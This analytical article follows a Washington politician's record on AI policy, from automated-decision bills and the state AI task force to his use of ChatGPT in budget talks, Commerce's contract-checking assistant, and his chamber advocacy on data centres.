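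Nguyen said legislatures are "fundamentally set up to solve yesterday's problems" when discussing AI's possible effect on jobs, which he thought deserved "important conversations". Much of the difficulty with automated decisions comes from older systems. The work group on which Pincus served found that developers had built many of Washington's systems years earlier, when methods for finding bias were less advanced. A legislature could order an audit of these systems even if it is slow to understand new technology.

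Nguyen told the legislators that enforcement would matter more than anything else in their bill, because it brings in lawyers and "that's when things get expensive". He was right that enforcement would decide much of the law's effect, but if it is left to the attorney general, taxpayers pay for the investigations, and violations go unpunished when the office lacks the staff to pursue them. Sundberg (2026) points out in *Washington Legislature Grapples with Slew of Bills Regulating AI* that removing the right to sue from a Washington bill can raise its official cost, because the attorney general's office then has to do all the enforcement work.

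### Washington after the 2026 session

By 2026 the main bills on automated decisions in the Washington State Legislature concerned companies. *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026), from Representative Cindy Ryu, covered AI systems used for decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A business would also have needed a risk management programme and a written assessment of the system's effects before using it.

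The bill explicitly exempted calculators and spreadsheets, which addressed an earlier complaint about Hasegawa's definitions. It also excluded government, so a parole board would not have had to comply, even though parole was on the bill's list of important decisions. The bill applied only where a business relied on the software's output without meaningful human consideration. A landlord whose staff seriously weighed each application would not have been covered, even if a biased score influenced them.

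CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, testified that vague definitions and burdensome requirements would raise costs and slow innovation. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, replied in EPIC's *Inside AI Policy* (2026) that the bill affected only "a small fraction of AI use cases" and asked for "extremely basic and commonsense safeguards". Williams has the stronger argument about scope, because the bill exempts many uses. CCIA's complaint about vague definitions has more merit, since a business would have had to judge for itself when human consideration was "meaningful".

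Ryu's bill was a compromise on enforcement. Courts could order a company to comply but could not award damages, according to an industry lobbyist's update, *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (Brewer, 2026). Pincus supported the bill but, in The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2157 (High-risk AI systems) testimony, follow-up mail, and thoughts on amendments*, asked for a penalty for repeated violations and a narrower "right to cure", the time a company gets to fix a violation before it faces consequences.

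Marko Liias's Senate bill, SB 6284, left enforcement to the attorney general alone and gave nobody else the right to sue, an approach Nguyen had accepted in the Privacy Act. It had six Democratic and three Republican sponsors, while Ryu's bill had only Democrats. Leaving out the right to sue may have attracted Republicans, but it was not enough to get the bill to a vote of the full Senate. LegiScan's *WA SB6284* (2026) shows that the bill stalled in the budget committee after a hearing on February 6. Ryu's bill cleared its committee in January and died in the House in February without a floor vote, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026).

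The Legislature passed a narrower rule that AI cannot be the sole basis for denying health care, but not Hasegawa's proposed general requirement that agencies report on and audit their automated systems. Brewer expected the bills on companies to return in 2027, supported by the state AI task force's recommendations.

Nguyen was running the Seattle chamber by then, and many of its members might have had to comply with such a law. Seattle Chamber's *Olympia Hits First Cutoff as Lawmakers Zero In on Data Centers, AI* (2026) described the Senate bill and its House companion, including the absence of a right to sue, without supporting or opposing them. The same update reported the chamber's support for two housing bills and Nguyen's testimony against a payroll tax. In a letter to members after the session (Seattle Chamber, 2026), Nguyen said the organisation had tracked and engaged on more than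 50 bills. He discussed taxes, housing and economic planning, but not AI.

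## Balancing innovation and oversight as senator and Commerce director

Senate Bill 5838, which Nguyen introduced in December 2023, created the AI task force to study the technology and recommend laws. It set no rules for companies or agencies. Bob Ferguson, then the state attorney general and now the governor, had asked for the bill, and Travis Couture, a Republican, sponsored the House version. Washington Senate Democrats' *Task force proposed to study impacts of artificial intelligence* (2024) put the cost at about $1.5 million over four years. That was a small fraction of the estimate for Hasegawa's bill on automated decisions, which was still before the Legislature that winter.

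### The case for studying first

"The Legislature is set up to solve yesterday's problems tomorrow," Nguyen said in support of the bill. Slowness alone is an odd reason to spend two more years on study, but his argument makes more sense alongside a remark from his 2024 interview on the Shift AI podcast, which GeekWire excerpted. He said that what Washington does often "becomes law in other places", so "we have to get it right". Other states copied the Washington Privacy Act even though it never passed in Washington, which supports his point about the state's influence.

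When the bill passed, Nguyen told the Washington State Attorney General's Office that "AI is like fire", with the potential to do both good and bad, and that "the data we put into it" mattered as well as how people used it. A few months earlier, in Connecticut, he had stressed only how people used it. Data matters for bias because a hiring program trained on a firm's past choices can repeat the firm's prejudices even if a manager uses it carefully. But the comparison with fire is a weak argument for waiting to regulate, since fire codes set requirements for builders before anyone is hurt.

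At the bill's first hearing, on January 10, 2024, he also said Washington was "leading the nation, if not the world" because of its technology companies and the investment they brought, and that the state should act in a way that was "mindful of the people who are being impacted". He added that a government body suited the work because it did not face the same "pressure to raise revenue". This was a milder version of his 2020 complaint about companies and profit, but it is only partly true, because governments tax the companies that sell chatbots. In 2026 Nguyen told GeekWire that almost all the growth in Seattle's budget since 2019 came from a payroll tax, and that about ten companies accounted for most of it.

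In the 2024 interview, Nguyen said regulation should address outcomes, and that there should be "a certain level of review" where an error could hurt someone. His examples were law enforcement, surveillance, financial matters and interviews. He did not say who would do the reviewing or what would happen to a system that failed. Hasegawa's bills had specified both.

### From 42 members to 19

The bill as introduced called for a task force of 42 members, and at the January hearing its size drew more complaints than anything else. GeekWire reported that Bob Battles of the Association of Washington Business called it "a very cumbersome size", even though the sponsors had already cut it from about 72. A state blockchain working group of about the same size, established in 2022, had never formally met because it could not get a majority of its members into one meeting. Nguyen said that most task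 forces struggle to find members and that this one would have to be trimmed "a little bit".

The Senate made the task force much smaller. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report E2SSB 5838* (2024) calls the result a nine-member committee, but the seats it lists add up to 13. The House then added six seats. One went to retailers and one to hotels and restaurants, whose associations had asked for more industry seats. Another went to the LGBTQ+ community, and two went to groups representing people whom algorithmic bias is especially likely to harm. The sixth came from splitting a seat that technology and business associations would have shared. Ryan Harkins of Microsoft, who had testified for Nguyen's facial recognition bill in 2020, later sat on the task force, as did Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington.

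The Senate passed the bill 31 to 18, and the House passed its version 68 to 28. The Senate then accepted the House's changes 30 to 19. Hasegawa was an original sponsor, but in the budget committee he joined five Republicans in making no recommendation for or against the bill.

The law required the task force to review existing protections, identify high-risk uses of AI, examine its effects on racial equity and civil liberties, and look for ways to support innovation. The House added algorithmic discrimination, transparency and legal remedies to the list. Every subcommittee needed at least one member from an advocacy group for communities vulnerable to algorithmic bias and one with industry expertise. This gave such communities only an advisory role, but the governor's veto in 2020 had denied them seats on the facial recognition task force.

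### Size, vagueness and the eleven recommendations

Todd Myers of the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, criticized the bill when it still proposed a 42-member task force. In *Senate Bill 5838, to create a government task force*, Myers (2024) counted only 11 seats for groups with some expertise in AI. The mandate ranged from civil liberties to testing systems before release, and Myers took this breadth as a sign that the sponsors did not know what they wanted to oversee. He thought the task force was "unlikely to deliver useful guidance".

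Myers was right about the task force's size, and legislators cut it by more than half. At least eight of the final 19 members worked in technology or technology policy, judging by the job titles on the Washington State Attorney General's Office website. That is a higher proportion than Myers had counted, although some of those jobs are in lobbying, not engineering. The task force also avoided the blockchain group's fate, as its eight subcommittees held more than 75 meetings (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026).

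The task force published reports in December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026, with a total of eleven recommendations. Some are specific enough to write into a statute. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's summary, the December 2025 report said that only qualified clinicians should decide to deny, delay or change health services, and that police officers should attest to the accuracy of reports they write with AI. Others are as vague as Myers feared. One is to adopt NIST's principles for trustworthy AI as a "guiding framework", which would not specify what a landlord, for example, has to do. Two of the eleven call for new advisory bodies. One, a permanent group on AI and emerging technology, resembles what the Washington Technology Industry Association (WTIA), a trade group, had wanted instead of the task force.

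Legislators introduced bills on eight of the recommendations and had enacted four of them, at least in part, by July 2026. The new laws regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and make health insurers' advance approval of treatment more transparent. They also strengthen enforcement against AI-generated sexual abuse images of children and require police to disclose their use of AI. The task force deserves less credit for the chatbot law, because it voted to recommend chatbot rules on April 24, 2026, after that year's 60-day session had ended.

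Each of the four laws addresses a particular problem, roughly as Myers had advised. Myers went further and wanted rules that ignored the tool altogether, as legislators mostly do with harms that happen over the internet. Nguyen's preference for regulating outcomes is close to this. However, some harms are hard to detect without rules about the tool. For example, discrimination law already forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their race, but an applicant who doesn't know that software produced the rejection, or how it scores other people, has little chance of proving discrimination.

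### Whether study delayed regulation

A task force can also give legislators a reason to delay regulation, though the Senate's summary of the testimony doesn't record anyone raising this objection. Most of the pressure over timing came from people who wanted to go slower. The original bill set the first report for December 2025 and the last for June 2027. Five business associations asked for a final report in late 2027, while Senator Lisa Wellman, a Democrat, wanted more frequent reports. The Legislature moved both of the bill's deadlines about a year earlier.

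Hasegawa's bill is the best evidence for the objection. Nguyen's committee approved the task force bill nine days after hearing it, but Hasegawa's bill did not advance that session. More study of government systems was hard to justify because a state work group had already studied them in 2021. Still, Hasegawa's earlier bills had failed before anyone proposed the task force, so the task force was probably not the main obstacle.

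The task force's recommendation closest to Nguyen's worry about "automated bias" came in December 2025, when it proposed that developers and users of high-risk AI should have to adopt and publish plans for managing its risks. Both 2026 bills on high-risk systems failed within about three months. The study may not have delayed the state much on this question, but it also did not lead to enough votes to pass either bill.

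Nguyen had little to do with most of these results. The task force first met in July 2024, and he probably gave up his seat on it when he left the Senate in January 2025. The Attorney General's Office thanks him as a past member without giving dates, but Marko Liias now has the Senate Democrats' seat. If Nguyen did leave in January, he served for about six months and saw only the first report, which seems to have contained only one of the eleven recommendations.

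### Using AI in government

Nguyen was by then an enthusiastic user of AI. As a new budget negotiator in the Senate, he had to argue over hundreds of items with only a one-line description of each. He said on the Shift AI podcast that he used ChatGPT to find out how long a programme had run, what it cost and what other states did, then presented this in meetings. "We won every single time," he said. He also used it to summarise long reports, estimating that he got 80 percent of the context in a minute instead of two hours. When his caucus leader gave him three days to negotiate a deal on forestry, he knew nothing about the subject, so he got basic talking points from ChatGPT and asked his staff about what it could not supply.

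Using ChatGPT this way is sensible for learning a subject quickly but risky for winning an argument about public money, because chatbots of that period often made up plausible figures. Nguyen did not describe checking the numbers, and colleagues with the same one-line descriptions could hardly check them during a meeting. Winning every time shows that he was persuasive, but it would be more reassuring if he had also described times when ChatGPT changed his mind.

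As director of the Department of Commerce, Nguyen oversaw about 850 employees and 485 programmes worth $8 billion. "The problem is bureaucracy," he told GeekWire in May 2025. He said technology start-ups liked to "move fast and break things", while in government "you move slow and you don't do anything". During the interview he demonstrated an AI assistant he had built in a weekend with OpenAI's technology. It checked compliance with the department's contracts and, according to GeekWire, reduced days of staff work to minutes.

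Nguyen called the department "an incubator" and said he would know it had succeeded "when other people start copying us". He called it "asinine" to put talented staff "in a corner to look at receipts", and wanted AI to take over routine jobs such as auditing invoices so that employees could design better programmes and talk to the people they served.

### Safeguards for the state's own AI

In GeekWire's report of the interview, Nguyen named no safeguards for these tools, such as a test of the assistant's accuracy or a way for a contractor to challenge its findings. The closest he had come was in 2024, when he said AI should "help augment" people's work and that high-risk uses needed review. He may have had checks in place that he didn't mention in an interview about speed.

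Checking contracts can affect whether an organisation gets paid, even if it seems harmless compared with police surveillance. Suppose the assistant examines 1,000 contracts and catches 45 of the 50 that have a real problem. Of the 950 sound contracts, 200 are with small community groups whose paperwork is less standard. The assistant wrongly flags 10 percent of these, or 20, and 2 percent of the other 750, or 15. Staff then review 80 contracts instead of 1,000, which saves a lot of work, but 35 of the 80 are false alarms and five bad contracts have gone through. A small group with a sound contract is also five times as likely as a larger organisation to have its payment held up.

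A trained employee who reads all 80 files and can overrule the assistant would catch most of the false alarms. Nguyen's facial recognition law requires this kind of meaningful human review for important decisions. But somebody has to compare the error rates to discover the gap between small and large organisations, and an accountability report would have required the department to do so. If Hasegawa's 2023 bill had passed, Commerce would probably have had to file such a report by January 2026 on any assistant like this that helped it make decisions about people.

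Nguyen's complaint about bureaucracy is hard to reconcile with his own legislation. An agency that wants to use facial recognition must file a notice, write a report, hold three community meetings and wait 90 days, and an official could call each of those steps bureaucracy. He might reasonably reply that surveillance deserves such treatment and contract paperwork doesn't. He would then need to say which other activities deserve it, especially if he wanted other agencies to follow his approach. His 2024 list of high-risk uses included "financial matters", which could well cover payments under a state contract.

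### Jobs and energy

When asked about work in 2025, Nguyen said he was "most worried about" a divide between people who can use AI and people who can't. He was less worried that the technology itself would eliminate jobs, and compared its arrival to that of computers and telephones. He had sounded less confident a year earlier, when he called the possible effect on jobs "a very real thing" and supported a basic income. He saw a basic income as a minimum that would help people afford food and housing while they learned new skills, and did not expect it to replace a salary.

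Training addresses the divide he described, but it helps less if employers need fewer workers. If AI lets two auditors do the work of ten, eight may have to find other work even if all ten learn to use it. Nguyen's answer at Commerce was to give people more valuable work, but that requires money to keep paying them. A week before the interview, Ferguson had signed a budget that cut the department's programmes, and managers had told several employees that their jobs would probably end. Those cuts came from a budget shortfall, not AI, but an agency short of money has a strong reason to cut jobs when AI saves staff time.

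In October 2025 Nguyen sat on the opening panel of Seattle AI Week. GeekWire's *A tale of two Seattles in the age of AI* (2025) described optimism on stage while the audience talked about Amazon's impending layoffs. *Choosing Abundance* (2025), by the event's organiser, WTIA, listed him among speakers who called for industry and government to work together, but did not quote him.

Nguyen thought technology needed electricity from the state more than anything else. If the whole department worked only on building energy capacity, he said in May, "that would do more for technology than anything." He meant transmission lines and battery storage as well as clean power plants. Here too he blamed bureaucracy. Helion, a fusion company in Everett, had told him it worried more about getting permits than about building its reactor, which he called "insane."

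He also thought the industry had neglected politics, and said its people had been "largely absent from these conversations". That may be true of engineers and founders, but their employers were involved, since trade groups for software and technology companies testified on his task force bill and Microsoft got a seat on the task force.

### Speaking for the chamber

Since joining the chamber in 2026, Nguyen has spoken about AI mainly as an industry that Seattle could lose. He told GeekWire that companies such as OpenAI and xAI were opening offices in neighbouring Bellevue partly because of Seattle's taxes and "rhetoric". He praised AI House, a waterfront start-up centre that the city and state helped fund, and said the chamber would probably make "strategic bets" on industries such as AI, clean technology and quantum computing. In a January letter to chamber members, he listed automation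 among the changes that Detroit, Pittsburgh and Cleveland had failed to adapt to. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Metro Chamber CEO says diversification is key for future economic growth* linked similar warnings to AI, but the remarks it quoted were about relying too heavily on one industry.

His most direct statements about regulation have concerned data centres, which run AI and other online services. In their February article against House Bill 2515, Nguyễn and Kurtenbach called data centres "critical infrastructure", comparable to roads and ports. They argued that large users already pay the full cost of their electricity service and that regulators can already stop companies from shifting costs onto households. They wrote that the state should build clean energy faster and regulate data centres "wisely". Apart from a general call for "high standards", they endorsed only rules already in force.

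Four companies proposed five data centres in Seattle that could together draw up to 369 megawatts, about a third of the city's average use, though two later withdrew. City councillors suggested a one-year moratorium on large data centres while they wrote rules. Nguyen told Axios Seattle (2026) that such policies were "more symbolic than they are functional" and that people could see the restrictions as "another attack on the technology industry". He said the projects would go elsewhere.

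He is probably right that a pause in one city will do little to reduce total demand for computing. But the council was also worried about Seattle's own grid and its residents' bills, and it helps with both if a project goes elsewhere. The council passed the moratorium 9 to 0 on June 9, and the mayor signed it two days later (Seattle City Clerk, 2026). Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) cited "immense public outcry" over the possible effects on the environment, infrastructure and the economy.

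At the chamber's annual meeting in September, Nguyen returned to the subject of growth. He warned that the region could not pay for housing, transit and public services unless it protected its $600 billion economy (Cook, 2026, *You cannot fund compassion from an empty treasury*).

Climate activists repeatedly interrupted the opening panel of the next Seattle AI Week on October 26 to protest against new data centres. *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week* (Bishop, 2026) reports that former governor Chris Gregoire, Seattle business leaders, and an adviser to Ferguson argued there that Washington must do more to stay competitive in AI. Nguyen has said similar things, but it is not clear whether he spoke there.
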